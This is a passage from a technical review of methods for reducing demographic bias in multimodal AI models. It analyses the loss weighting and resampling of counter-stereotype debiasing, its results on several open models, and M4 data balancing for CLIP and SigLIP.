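The model labels too few Black women as nurses, so a picture of a Black female nurse should count slightly more than average. Dividing her group's true share by its predicted share would give a weight of 1.19. But CSD compares only the skew values 0.59 and −0.46, uses 0.59 because it is further from zero, and so treats her as an over-predicted woman. Her picture gets a loss weight of 0.56 and a 63 per cent chance of appearing in an epoch, so it counts for 0.35 of an ordinary example instead of 1.19.

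The rule is also unstable near the point where two attributes are equally skewed. If the Black share of predicted nurses fell from 9 to 7.8 per cent, the Skew for Black people would be −0.61 and would override the one for women. The loss weight of the same picture would rise from 0.56 to 1.8, and its average number of copies from 0.63 to 1.5. A change of about one predicted nurse in a hundred would therefore increase the product of the two almost eightfold.

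One remedy would be to calculate Skew for combined groups, such as young Black women. The CMSC training set has about 2,700 images per concept and 28 such groups, or about 95 images per group. This is enough for a rough estimate, though chance would affect the weights more than it does now. Cheng and colleagues generated their images for combined groups, so the necessary labels exist.

### Weights that do not average to one

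Kamiran and Calders's weights add up to the number of people in the dataset, so they redistribute influence without increasing the total. CSD's weights don't keep the total fixed in this way, so one female and one male nurse together count for 2 in direct fine-tuning but for 0.35 + 10 = 10.35 in CSD, about five times as much.

The effect of a larger loss weight depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a loss five times as large moves the parameters five times as far, just as raising the learning rate would. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which largely cancels a constant factor. Relative weights still matter under Adam, both among nurses and across concepts. If the male nurses' gradients are large, they make up more of each step, and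 concepts with little skew make up less. Cheng and colleagues don't name their optimiser.

Larger steps can reduce Skew by themselves. When Cheng and colleagues raised the learning rate for Bunny-8B fiftyfold, from 0.0000001 to 0.000005, its MinSkew@C on FairFace improved from −1.07 to −0.86. But its score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, fell from 65 to 41 per cent, so they kept the lower rate. Some of CSD's advantage over direct fine-tuning could therefore come from stronger training rather than from its emphasis on neglected groups. The resampled list is also about 30 per cent longer in the nurse example, which adds steps to each epoch. Dividing the weights by their average and fixing the number of steps would separate these effects.

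Large loss weights can also make training unstable. In one of An and colleagues' toy problems, resampling remains stable near the better solution at learning rates up to 2. With a loss weight of 6, their formulas give a limit of 0.33, one sixth of the limit for resampling. The limits for a real MLLM are unknown, but CSD's very small learning rates probably reduce the risk somewhat.

### Why the effect of weights can fade

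Loss weights may have little lasting effect in a network large enough to fit all its training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relation to that number. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of these experiments with consistent results.

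The shape of the loss explains the fading. Call the lead of the correct answer's score over that of its rival the margin, $m$. Once the model gets an example right by a wide margin, the cross-entropy loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and SFLoss multiplies it by $e^{-\text{Skew}}$:

$$e^{-\text{Skew}} \times e^{-m} = e^{-(m + \text{Skew})}$$

Weighting an example thus has the same effect as shifting its margin by its Skew. For a picture of a male nurse to have the same weighted loss as one of a female nurse, its margin must be 0.59 + 1.61 = 2.2 larger. That is a large difference if typical margins are 1 or 2. But a network that already classifies every training picture correctly can keep lowering its loss by increasing all margins, and when they reach 50, a difference of 2.2 hardly affects where the boundary between two answers lies.

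Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that a linear classifier approaches the same boundary with or without weights if some boundary separates the classes perfectly. Weights can still change how quickly it gets there, and training is faster if the examples closest to the boundary have more weight. That should often be true of CSD, which gives more weight to groups that the model tends to misclassify. If no boundary separates the classes perfectly, the weights permanently affect where the classifier's boundary ends up. Some CMSC concepts may not be perfectly separable. For example, the descriptions for "career" and "earning money" both include a person in a suit at a desk with a laptop, once in a modern office and once in a home office. A very large model could still separate such classes by memorising which picture has which label.

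Resampling does not necessarily avoid the problem. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving an example a whole-number weight is the same as repeating it, and repetition doesn't move the decision boundary that training eventually reaches. They attribute the weights' fading effect to loss functions with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy. SFLoss also has an exponential tail. With a loss that falls more slowly at large margins, the weights kept their effect, and test accuracy was up to 9 per cent better than with weighted cross-entropy.

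When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training set, the networks favoured the other class even after long training, and loss weights did not correct this. CSD's removal is mostly temporary because it draws a new sample for each epoch. It leaves out about 37 per cent of the examples of female nurses in an epoch, but if Skew stayed the same, only 5 per cent of the total would be missing from all of the first three epochs.

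*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the negative result to weights that change during training, as CSD's can, provided that they settle at positive values. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training with equal weights.) In a small demonstration with six handwritten digits, ordinary training, fixed weights and changing weights all led to the same parameters. CSD's weights would settle at positive values if Skew were measured again on the training pictures. A model that labels all of them correctly has zero Skew, so every weight becomes 1 and CSD turns into direct fine-tuning.

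Zhai and colleagues' proofs apply to linear models and very wide networks trained for a very long time. CSD's training is probably much too short to meet that condition. In the 2024 version, Cheng and colleagues used learning rates of one millionth or less, and a training session took about 18 GPU hours. Developers usually fine-tune the text model BERT for 3 or 4 epochs, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiments with it, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain the early benefit of weighting with a simplified model, which learns to distinguish the common classes first in ordinary training but learns the rare ones at the same time when the loss is weighted.

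The weights therefore plausibly affect CSD's results, but the size of the effect should depend on when training stops. Direct fine-tuning might reach the same Skew later, in which case the weights would save time without making the model fairer. Cheng and colleagues compare the methods only at the end of training, so their results cannot rule this out. Measuring Skew at regular intervals, and continuing direct fine-tuning until Skew stopped improving, would show whether direct fine-tuning catches up.

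## What counter-stereotype debiasing achieved on four models

Cheng and colleagues tried CSD on LLaVA-7B, LLaVA-13B, Qwen-VL-7B and Bunny-8B, four open models from 2023 and 2024. They fine-tuned each model on the CMSC training images and then measured its Skew on the CMSC test images, the real faces in FairFace and the synthetic images of workers in SocialCounterfactuals. They also checked whether the models had become worse at other tasks, using three general benchmarks, VQAv2 (ordinary questions about photographs), TextVQA (questions about text in images) and MMBench (multiple-choice questions on a range of skills).

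The main comparison is with direct fine-tuning on the same images with equal weights. The second baseline, POPE, involves no training. It is a test of whether models report objects that aren't in a picture, and Cheng and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it to remove bias. Its results were erratic. POPE beat CSD on only one score, Bunny-8B's MinSkew on SocialCounterfactuals (−0.34 against −0.40). On CMSC it made MinSkew worse for all four models, in Bunny's case from −1.58 to −2.81.

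### Balanced data and weighting

The table gives MaxSkew@C and MinSkew@C for the original models, for direct fine-tuning and for CSD. Values closer to zero are better.

| Model | Training | CMSC Max | CMSC Min | FairFace Max | FairFace Min | SocialCounterfactuals Max | SocialCounterfactuals Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | None | 1.48 | −1.62 | 0.65 | −2.88 | 0.40 | −2.06 |
| | Direct | 0.81 | −0.71 | 0.49 | −1.02 | 0.36 | −0.47 |
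| | CSD | 0.56 | −0.49 | 0.40 | −0.86 | 0.31 | −0.35 |
| LLaVA-13B | None | 0.54 | −1.67 | 0.59 | −3.36 | 0.38 | −2.57 |
| | Direct | 0.46 | −1.51 | 0.41 | −1.31 | 0.41 | −0.47 |
| | CSD | 0.42 | −0.82 | 0.38 | −0.71 | 0.37 | −0.31 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | None | 1.10 | −1.51 | 0.85 | −1.63 | 0.60 | −0.61 |
| | Direct | 1.02 | −0.82 | 0.69 | −1.39 | 0.40 | −0.28 |
| | CSD | 0.72 | −0.62 | 0.26 | −0.77 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
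| Bunny-8B | None | 1.42 | −1.58 | 0.53 | −1.14 | 0.61 | −0.43 |
| | Direct | 0.90 | −0.82 | 0.42 | −1.00 | 0.59 | −0.42 |
| | CSD | 0.16 | −0.77 | 0.26 | −0.90 | 0.55 | −0.40 |

CSD beats direct fine-tuning on all 24 scores, but much of its improvement over the original models comes from the balanced data. Direct fine-tuning on that data provides a median of 64 per cent of the total gain across the scores. For LLaVA-7B on CMSC, it accounts for 0.68 of the 0.92 fall in MaxSkew, or 74 per cent. For Qwen-VL on FairFace, however, MaxSkew fell from 0.85 to 0.69 with direct fine-tuning and to 0.26 with CSD, so weighting accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. Some of the gain from weighting may come from the larger training steps that CSD's weights can cause, rather than from their emphasis on neglected groups.

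Fine-tuning LLaVA-7B with SFLoss improved its MinSkew on FairFace by 70 per cent, as Cheng and colleagues report, but direct fine-tuning without SFLoss improved it by 65 per cent, so the weighting accounts for only a small part of the gain.

The weighting also helped least on SocialCounterfactuals, which is probably the most informative test because it has intended answers and wasn't part of the training. CSD improved MaxSkew there by only 0.03 to 0.10 over direct fine-tuning, and MinSkew by 0.02 to 0.16. On the CMSC test, a model can lower its Skew by learning how the image generator draws each concept, since the test images come from the same descriptions as the training images. FairFace has no correct answers, so a model could lower its Skew by guessing.

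The doubts about how the researchers calculated Skew apply here too. They report that the original LLaVA-13B had a Skew of 1.6 for old people and the concept "belligerent", an outlier that disappeared with CSD. But the Skew for an age group with half of the images cannot exceed 0.69 in natural logarithms.

### Resampling and SFLoss separately

Cheng and colleagues also trained each model with resampling alone and with SFLoss alone. For LLaVA-7B, SFLoss accounted for most of the improvement. MaxSkew on CMSC was 0.81 with direct fine-tuning, 0.77 with resampling, 0.58 with SFLoss and 0.56 with both. For LLaVA-13B, resampling helped more. MinSkew on FairFace was −1.31 with direct fine-tuning, −1.05 with SFLoss, −0.82 with resampling and −0.71 with both. SFLoss alone did better than resampling alone on 13 of the 24 scores and worse on the other 11.

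That is surprisingly even, because the loss weights are much stronger on paper. One possible reason is the one An and colleagues identified, that large loss weights make training steps more variable than resampling does. It may also be that a moderate push is enough and anything beyond it adds little. The ablation can't distinguish between these explanations. (The paper's text makes resampling look better than it was, giving Qwen-VL a MinSkew of −0.62 on CMSC with resampling alone. In the results table, that number belongs to the full method and resampling has −0.74.)

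Using both halves gave the best result on all 24 scores, and again on all 24 in the 2024 version, for which Cheng and colleagues trained the models on different data. Some margins are tiny, such as 0.5532 against 0.5534 for Bunny's MaxSkew on SocialCounterfactuals. CSD uses random numbers to select its pictures, so two runs with identical settings would probably differ by more than that, and one would expect a few reversals. Cheng and colleagues report a single score for each setting and no spread over repeated runs. Qwen-VL's drop from 0.69 to 0.26 on FairFace is probably too large to be due to chance, but differences of a few hundredths may mean nothing.

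### Training on occupations alone

In the 2024 version, the researchers trained on SocialCounterfactuals, which covers only occupations. LLaVA-7B's MaxSkew on CMSC still fell, from 1.48 to 0.81 with direct fine-tuning and to 0.73 with weighting. Its MinSkew changed little, from −1.62 to −1.60 with direct fine-tuning and to −1.50 with weighting, so the model still underrepresented some groups almost as much as before on concepts absent from its training, such as "belligerent" and "good student".

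On FairFace, by contrast, the weighting improved MinSkew over direct fine-tuning by about 0.9 for both LLaVA models and Qwen-VL, but by only 0.04 for Bunny. Direct fine-tuning worsened Qwen-VL's MinSkew from −1.63 to −1.82, while fine-tuning with the weighting improved it to −0.92. The weighting probably helped here because the FairFace test uses occupations from SocialCounterfactuals, so the weights targeted the same associations that the test measures.

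LLaVA-7B has the same MinSkew on FairFace, −0.8622, after CSD training on SocialCounterfactuals and after CSD training on CMSC. Two models trained on different images are very unlikely to agree to four decimal places, so one of the values may be a copying error.

### Training on one group of concepts

Cheng and colleagues also split CMSC into its personality, responsibility and education concepts, trained on one group at a time and tested on everything. They conclude that CSD was the most effective strategy in all of these tests, but it did worse than direct fine-tuning in two of the 120 comparisons in their tables. When they trained and tested LLaVA-7B on personality, its MaxSkew fell from 2.50 to 2.00 with CSD and to 1.67 with direct fine-tuning. MinSkew improved from −0.85 to −0.67, so CSD helped the most neglected groups but left the most favoured ones further ahead than direct fine-tuning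 did. The other difference was small. LLaVA-13B, also trained on personality, had a MaxSkew on FairFace of 0.594 with CSD, 0.584 with direct fine-tuning and 0.586 without any training. The tables print both of the worse CSD scores in bold, which is supposed to mark the better result.

Narrow training sometimes increased bias elsewhere, with or without weighting, which is a more serious problem than two losses in 120. The table shows how Qwen-VL's MinSkew on FairFace, initially −1.63, changed with different training data.

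| Qwen-VL trained on | Direct fine-tuning | CSD |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | −3.16 | −3.10 |
| Responsibility | −3.47 | −3.01 |
| Education | −1.68 | −1.35 |
| All of CMSC | −1.39 | −0.77 |

Training on personality alone nearly doubled the size of the skew, and the weights barely helped. After training on education, LLaVA-7B's MinSkew on SocialCounterfactuals similarly worsened, from −2.06 to −2.45 with direct fine-tuning and to −2.38 with CSD. Weights based on a model's personality judgements contain no information about which occupations it associates with which groups. A developer who uses CSD on a few concepts should therefore also test the model on others.

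The same experiments contain CSD's strongest results. After training on education, Qwen-VL's MaxSkew on the education concepts fell from 2.41 to 2.35 with direct fine-tuning and to 0.24 with CSD. Bunny's MinSkew on education went from −3.87 to −3.70 with direct fine-tuning and to −1.84 with CSD.

Bunny's MaxSkew in that last test is oddly low, at 0.06. A Skew of −1.84, in natural logarithms, means that a race received only 16 per cent of its true share. If one race in each concept received so little, the other six would have to make up the difference, and the highest of their Skews would be at least 0.13. The two scores are compatible only if one or two of the seven concepts account for nearly all of the remaining under-representation, for example because the model never assigned those concepts to some race.

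### Which parts of the model to train

A stereotype could come from the image encoder, the language model or their interaction, so Cheng and colleagues trained the whole of each model. They checked this choice on LLaVA-7B. Direct fine-tuning lowered its MaxSkew from 1.48 to 0.98 when they trained only the language component, to 1.00 when they trained only the visual component, and to 0.81 when they trained the whole model. Training either component alone achieved more than 70 per cent of the full reduction. This suggests that either one can largely compensate for bias in the other, so the experiment doesn't show where the bias comes from.

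Cheng and colleagues also tried LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additional matrices. It reached 0.99, which they compare with 0.56 for CSD. They don't specify whether the LoRA run used CSD's weights. If it didn't, the fair comparison is with direct fine-tuning at 0.81, and LoRA's disadvantage is 0.18 rather than 0.43. They also say that training a single component may harm general ability, but give no benchmark scores to support this.

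### General ability and the learning rate

The next table shows accuracy on the general benchmarks in per cent, in the order original, direct fine-tuning and CSD.

| Model | VQAv2 | MMBench | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 78.5 / 78.1 / 78.2 | 64.7 / 63.9 / 64.2 | 58.2 / 58.2 / 58.4 |
| LLaVA-13B | 80.0 / 79.2 / 79.8 | 67.7 / 67.3 / 68.3 | 61.3 / 61.0 / 61.4 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 79.4 / 79.4 / 79.4 | 74.1 / 74.8 / 75.6 | 61.4 / 60.9 / 60.9 |
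| Bunny-8B | 82.6 / 82.5 / 82.4 | 76.5 / 76.4 / 76.3 | 65.3 / 65.2 / 65.2 |

Cheng and colleagues describe the effect as below 0.5 per cent for all models and benchmarks. This is slightly wrong, mostly because it understates the gains. The largest loss with CSD was 0.51 points, for Qwen-VL on TextVQA, and the largest gain was 1.45 points, for the same model on MMBench. CSD did at least as well as direct fine-tuning in 10 of the 12 cases, so the weighting itself does not seem to have lowered scores on these benchmarks.

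Qwen-VL's six benchmark results after fine-tuning on CMSC match, to two decimals, the six that Cheng and colleagues published in 2024 for fine-tuning on SocialCounterfactuals. The researchers probably carried the old numbers over without testing the new models. If so, the evidence that training on CMSC doesn't harm ability comes only from the two LLaVA models and Bunny.

It also depends on a low learning rate, since Bunny's accuracy on TextVQA collapsed when Cheng and colleagues raised the rate fiftyfold. They chose the final learning rates for LLaVA and Bunny to preserve benchmark performance, and their published chart of this trade-off uses TextVQA. The stable TextVQA scores in the main results are therefore partly due to that choice.

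The higher learning rate improved Bunny's MinSkew on FairFace from −1.07 to −0.86, but the −1.07 comes from the model trained on SocialCounterfactuals. CSD with CMSC data and the low learning rate gave −0.90, and the TextVQA score stayed at 65.2 per cent. Changing the data therefore achieved most of the improvement that came from raising the learning rate fiftyfold.

### Whether the models still recognise the concepts

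None of the three benchmarks measures whether a model can tell a scientist from an artist, and Cheng and colleagues don't report how often their models chose the right concept in CMSC or SocialCounterfactuals. A lower Skew therefore has at least three possible explanations. The model may rely less on race, gender and age, or it may have started to guess. It may also have learned to identify the concepts from clothes and surroundings, which lowers Skew even if the stereotype persists and would still determine the model's answer when a picture is ambiguous.

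Guessing is least likely on CMSC because the models trained on the correct answers for that dataset. Guessing is harder to rule out on FairFace.

A small user study gives some indirect evidence. Cheng and colleagues showed people images with answers from the original LLaVA and from the model trained with CSD, and asked which answer was more appropriate. In their examples, LLaVA called a tool user a weapon user and a university student a bad student, while CSD gave the intended answers. CSD received 85 per cent of the votes. The researchers don't say how many participants or images they used, or how they selected the images. If they chose only images on which the two models disagreed, the result would leave out cases where both were right or both were wrong. They also didn't include answers from a directly fine-tuned model, so we can't tell from the votes whether the weighting improved the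 answers.

### An independent comparison

Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness*, tested CSD against their own debiasing method. They applied CSD to Janus-Pro-7B, which can generate images as well as answer questions about them. They used both halves of CSD with the original thresholds, trained for five epochs on about 34,000 CMSC images and tested on 2,000 others. They measured the average absolute Skew over all groups and concepts, separately for gender, race and age. This average is less sensitive to a single extreme group than MaxSkew or MinSkew.

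| Janus-Pro-7B | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Balanced data, equal weights | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| CSD | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

For gender and race, balanced data with equal weights achieved at least 90 per cent of CSD's improvement, a larger share than in most of Cheng and colleagues' results. Weighting mattered only for age, where equal weights made the skew slightly worse and CSD reduced it somewhat. The comparison is imperfect because the version with equal weights also included training data for writing text and generating images. Lin and colleagues don't report how much results varied across repeated runs either, so the differences of 0.01 and 0.02 are too small to interpret.

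The race scores also give some evidence about concept accuracy. With 2,000 test images, there are only about 16 for each race in each concept, so a model that guessed at random would get a race score of about 0.2. The original Janus scored 0.25, barely above that. After CSD it scored 0.03, so the count for a race was off by about half a picture on average, which is hard to achieve without putting nearly every picture under the right concept. Janus had therefore probably learned CMSC's labels, and much of its improvement on race may reflect fewer random mistakes rather than weaker racial stereotypes.

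The remaining skew for age fits this explanation, because CMSC's descriptions of young and old people in the three school concepts also differ in clothes and surroundings. A model that relies on these details will be skewed for age but not necessarily for gender or race. CSD's extra weight would then go toward correcting a flaw in the dataset.

Lin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for Janus, which is 20 times the rate Cheng and colleagues used for LLaVA and 100 times the rate they used for Bunny. Bunny's ability to read text had already collapsed at half the rate used for Janus. Janus may tolerate a higher rate than Bunny, but Lin and colleagues' quality measures would probably not detect such damage. They checked how fluent the model's image descriptions were and how well the descriptions matched the images, and CSD changed neither noticeably. They didn't run TextVQA or a similar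 test.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to tasks without an input image, and found that it did not. When Janus wrote about people's occupations, its descriptions differed by gender, race and age as much as before. In the pictures it generated, gender balance fell slightly from 0.25 to 0.23 and racial balance from 0.24 to 0.22, on a scale where 1 means equal shares. CSD's inventors never promised such an effect, since its loss applies only to questions about images. But the associations between groups and occupations evidently remained in the parameters that Janus uses for all three tasks.

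## Balancing the training data of CLIP

CSD corrects a model after training, but developers can also balance the training data itself. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on more than 150 versions of CLIP. CLIP matches pictures with captions, and many MLLMs use its image encoder. Google has since used their method for SigLIP 2, a family of encoders released in 2025.

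### Representation bias and association bias

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias. Representation bias means that one group is favoured overall, even where no person is involved, and association bias means that a group is tied to a particular concept. Let $s_k$ be 1 if a picture shows group $k$ and 0 otherwise, let $y_r$ be 1 if it shows concept $r$, and let $\pi_k$ be the share that group $k$ should have. For a dataset, the two biases are:

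$$\text{RB} = \max_k \left|\pi_k - \mathbb{E}[s_k]\right| \qquad \text{AB} = \max_{k,r} \left|\mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k = 1] - \mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k = 0]\right|$$

Web data have both representation bias and association bias. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled about 200 million people in a public dataset of captioned pictures. About 42 per cent were men and 35 per cent women, which is a representation bias. Among pictures whose captions contained words about crime, the share showing people perceived as Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the whole dataset, which is an association bias.

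The same definitions apply to a model, with its probabilities in place of the labels. To measure representation bias, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues gave CLIP 8,000 pictures from ImageNet, most of which show no people, and compared the probabilities for "man" and "woman". CLIP should favour neither word when the picture shows a car, for example. To measure association bias, they compared how strongly CLIP matched photographs of men and photographs of women with the names of occupations.

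### How M4 assigns weights

Their balancing algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), gives each pair of picture and caption a weight $q$. The weighted data must satisfy two sets of constraints, one for each kind of bias:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k - \pi_k)\,y_r]\right| \le \epsilon_D \qquad \left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k - \pi_k)]\right| \le \epsilon_R$$

If the second expression is zero, each group has its target share of the weighted data. If the first is also zero, group and concept are uncorrelated, which for binary variables means they are independent. The tolerances $\epsilon_D$ and $\epsilon_R$ allow small deviations.

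Many sets of weights can satisfy the constraints, so M4 searches for the set closest to a chosen average weight $\eta$. It processes the data one pair at a time.

1. An image classifier and a keyword search in the caption label the pair with perceived gender and occupation.
2. M4 writes these labels as a vector $a$, which records how the pair affects each constraint. If women should make up half of the data, a female nurse adds 0.5 to the imbalance among nurses and a male nurse subtracts 0.5.
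3. M4 calculates the weight from $a$ and a list of penalties $v$, one for each side of each constraint.
4. It raises the penalties for imbalances that the pair makes worse and lowers those for imbalances that it reduces. It also adjusts a number $\mu$ that keeps the average weight at $\eta$.
5. Once the penalties have settled, each pair stays in the dataset with probability $q$.

The published formula for the weight simplifies to:

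$$q = \min\left\{Q,\ \max\left\{0,\ \eta - \frac{v^\top a + \mu}{u}\right\}\right\}$$

$Q$ is the largest weight allowed, which is 1 when the weights are probabilities. A developer can protect valuable examples by giving them a high utility $u$, which keeps their weights near the average.

In an example dataset of 1,000 pictures of one person each, 400 show women and 600 show men. Of the 100 nurses, 80 are women. The following weights are for a target of 50 per cent women, with no tolerance and as few deletions as possible.

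| Group | Pictures | Weight | Pictures kept on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, nurses | 80 | 0.25 | 20 |
| Men, nurses | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Women, other | 320 | 1 | 320 |
| Men, other | 580 | 0.55 | 320 |

Balancing with M4 raises the share of women in the data from 40 to 50 per cent. The share of nurses falls from 20 to 6 per cent among women and rises from 3 to 6 per cent among men. Kamiran and Calders's reweighing would have given female nurses a weight of 0.5 and male nurses a weight of 3, which removes the association between gender and nursing but leaves women at 40 per cent of the data. M4 also works with many overlapping groups and concepts. However, with weights capped at 1, it can only delete pictures, and in this example it deletes about a third of them.

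The constraints are weak for rare concepts because they average over the whole dataset. If only one picture in 10,000 shows a nurse, the dataset would satisfy a tolerance of 0.0001 even if every nurse were a woman. The tolerance must therefore be much smaller than the frequency of the rarest concept that matters.

Labels from images and captions also have to stay separate, because their biases can cancel out when combined. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give an example with eight image-caption pairs in which the images link a group to an occupation and the captions link the occupation to everyone else. If a label counts as present when either source contains it, the correlation is exactly zero, yet CLIP's image encoder and text encoder would each learn from biased data.

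### Why M4 also balances proxies

Balanced data do not guarantee balanced predictions. In a test on census records, the rates at which a small network predicted a high income for men and for women differed by 18.6 percentage points. M4 reduced this gap to 9.1 points but raised the error rate from 14.5 to 15.6 per cent. Methods that change the training objective or adjust the finished classifier reduced the gap to about 1 point, with error rates between 16.4 and 19.9 per cent. Even if income and sex are independent in the balanced records, other columns can still reveal a person's sex.

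Pictures have the same problem. Even if a dataset contains as many female pilots as male ones, CLIP may still associate pilots with men if men appear more often with machines, because a cockpit looks like a machine. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore used a language model to list objects that might link gender to an occupation. The 42 proxies it listed included briefcases, helmets, sewing and vacuum cleaners. In one version of the data, M4 removed the correlation of gender with these proxies as well as with occupation.

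The argument holds fully only if the list of proxies is complete. The researchers point out that balancing only some of them can even strengthen the remaining dependence. Adding constraints also makes each one harder to satisfy, and this showed in the experiments. Including proxies reduced representation bias further, especially in models with large representations, but association bias was worse than when balancing for gender and occupation alone.

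### When balancing takes place

The researchers trained each CLIP model on a billion image-text pairs from WebLI, a dataset Google collected from the web. They varied the size of the encoders (30 or 100 million parameters each) and the length of the vectors, and ran each setting with three random seeds. M4 kept 90 per cent of the data, the most it could keep while still meeting the constraints. To find out how quickly CLIP learns and unlearns a bias, the researchers switched some models from the original to the balanced data, or the other way round, after 10 or 90 per cent of the training.

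Balancing reduced both kinds of bias, whereas longer training on the original data did not reduce representation bias and worsened association bias. This somewhat eases the concern raised by Byrd and Lipton's finding that the effect of weights fades in long training. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argue that a model that sees billions of examples only a few times each cannot fit them all perfectly, so the composition of the data continues to matter.

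The timing of balancing affected the two biases differently. Representation bias depended mainly on the most recent data, even if they made up only the last 10 per cent of training. Late balancing is therefore effective against it, but further training on ordinary web data can bring the bias back. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, and the order of the data made little difference. Balancing only the last tenth of training thus removed only a small part of this bias, and the researchers recommend using balanced data from the start.

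A likely reason is that a general preference for "man" is a single error that almost any batch of balanced data can correct, while CLIP learns about nurses, pilots and judges separately, and each appears rarely in the data.

This result partly supports the analogy with acidic water, in which old data keep their influence and balanced data only dilute it. It is harder to reconcile with the results of Cheng and colleagues, where fine-tuning on balanced data with equal weights accounted for most of the improvement. The last tenth of CLIP's training used 100 million pairs, about 2,000 times the number of pictures in CMSC. But every picture in CMSC trains the model on the exact question used in the test, which web captions seldom do. A small amount of balanced data may therefore change a model's answers to one type of question without changing its associations in general. This would also be consistent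 with the failure of CSD to carry over to Janus's stories and generated pictures.

### Why classification improved and retrieval suffered

Balancing made CLIP better at classifying pictures but worse at retrieval, which means finding the caption that matches a picture or the reverse. The gains in classification were small. In a test that gave the model ten examples of each class, accuracy on Caltech, a benchmark of everyday objects, rose from 88.9 to 89.2 per cent with balancing and to 89.6 per cent with proxies. Across all models, however, the effects on both classification and retrieval were statistically significant.

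The cause turned out to be simple. M4 had removed about a quarter of the objects labelled "adult" from the data and left most other statistics unchanged. Few pictures in ImageNet have labels that refer to people, so a model that sees fewer people and more of everything else does better there. In COCO, a standard retrieval benchmark, about 40 per cent of the pictures have captions that mention people. (The true share is a little lower, because the keyword search also counted "The cat grooms itself" as a groom and found a "mom" in the word "moment".)

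Alabdulmohsin and colleagues confirmed this by deleting pictures of people at random. Classification again improved and retrieval again got worse, so the deletions had harmed retrieval, not the weakening of stereotypes. When they kept the pictures and replaced words such as "female" and "gentlemen" in the captions with neutral ones, quality hardly changed. The algorithm also allows weights above 1, which might avoid losing pictures of people, but the researchers chose deletion because it had tended to work better than weighting in earlier research.

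### SigLIP and better data

The drop in retrieval performance disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with SigLIP, a successor to CLIP that judges separately whether each picture and caption belong together, instead of ranking all captions in a batch against one another. They also discarded poorly matched pairs and trained on 10 billion examples instead of 1 billion. The balanced data included the proxies.

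| Measure | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Association bias, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Association bias, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Association bias, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet accuracy without examples (%) | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| COCO, right caption in top five (%) | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| COCO, right picture in top five (%) | 73.4 | 73.7 |
| Flickr, right caption in top five (%) | 98.5 | 98.8 |
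| Flickr, right picture in top five (%) | 94.3 | 94.9 |

To measure bias, SigLIP is shown a picture of a man and one of a woman and has to pick the nurse, for example. The bias score is the largest gap between the genders for any occupation. A score of 38.8 means that the model picked one gender 69 per cent of the time, and 29.9 means 65 per cent. Balancing removed between 12 and 28 per cent of the worst association, a modest success for data that were balanced from the start.

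The loss function, the filter and the amount of training all changed together, so it is unclear why retrieval no longer got worse. With ten times as many examples, the training data probably includes enough people even if a quarter of them are missing. That could explain why retrieval did not get worse, but not why it improved. The improvements may be partly due to chance, since they are about 1 point or less and the researchers do not report how much SigLIP's results vary across repeated runs.

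*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025) applied the same filtering in a much larger training run, with 40 billion examples. Representation bias in the large encoder fell from 35.5 to 7.3 per cent, which means the model matches random objects with "men" about 57 per cent of the time instead of 86. Retrieval also improved, with the encoder ranking the right COCO picture first for 54.7 per cent of captions, up from 51.2. But SigLIP 2 also learned to write captions and reconstruct hidden parts of pictures, and it used data in more languages, so it is unclear how much balancing contributed to these gains. Still, the results show that strong debiasing is compatible with better retrieval.

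The smaller base encoder kept more of its bias, which fell only from 35.6 to 19.4 per cent. Tschannen and colleagues observe that larger models tend to be less biased, yet the large and base versions of the original SigLIP were equally biased. Another possible explanation is the timing effect. The base encoders had an extra final stage in which a larger model selected the examples, and if that selection contained more men than women, it could have brought some of the bias back.

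Tschannen and colleagues also wanted to reduce associations between gender and occupation, but they report no measurement of them. Their second fairness measure, the difference in accuracy between household objects from rich and poor homes, barely changed (from 32.0 to 31.1 points for the large encoder). Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, warn that using CLIP to select good image-text pairs may reduce the cultural diversity of a dataset. A filter that improves retrieval on Western benchmarks could therefore make a model less fair across cultures.

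### Weights from the data and weights from the model

M4 calculates its weights from the labels in the data, so a picture of a male nurse has the same weight for every model, whereas CSD's weights depend on each model's answers. On a dataset that is already roughly balanced, such as CMSC, M4's weights would be nearly equal, so using them would amount to direct fine-tuning. The same is true of Kamiran and Calders's reweighing.

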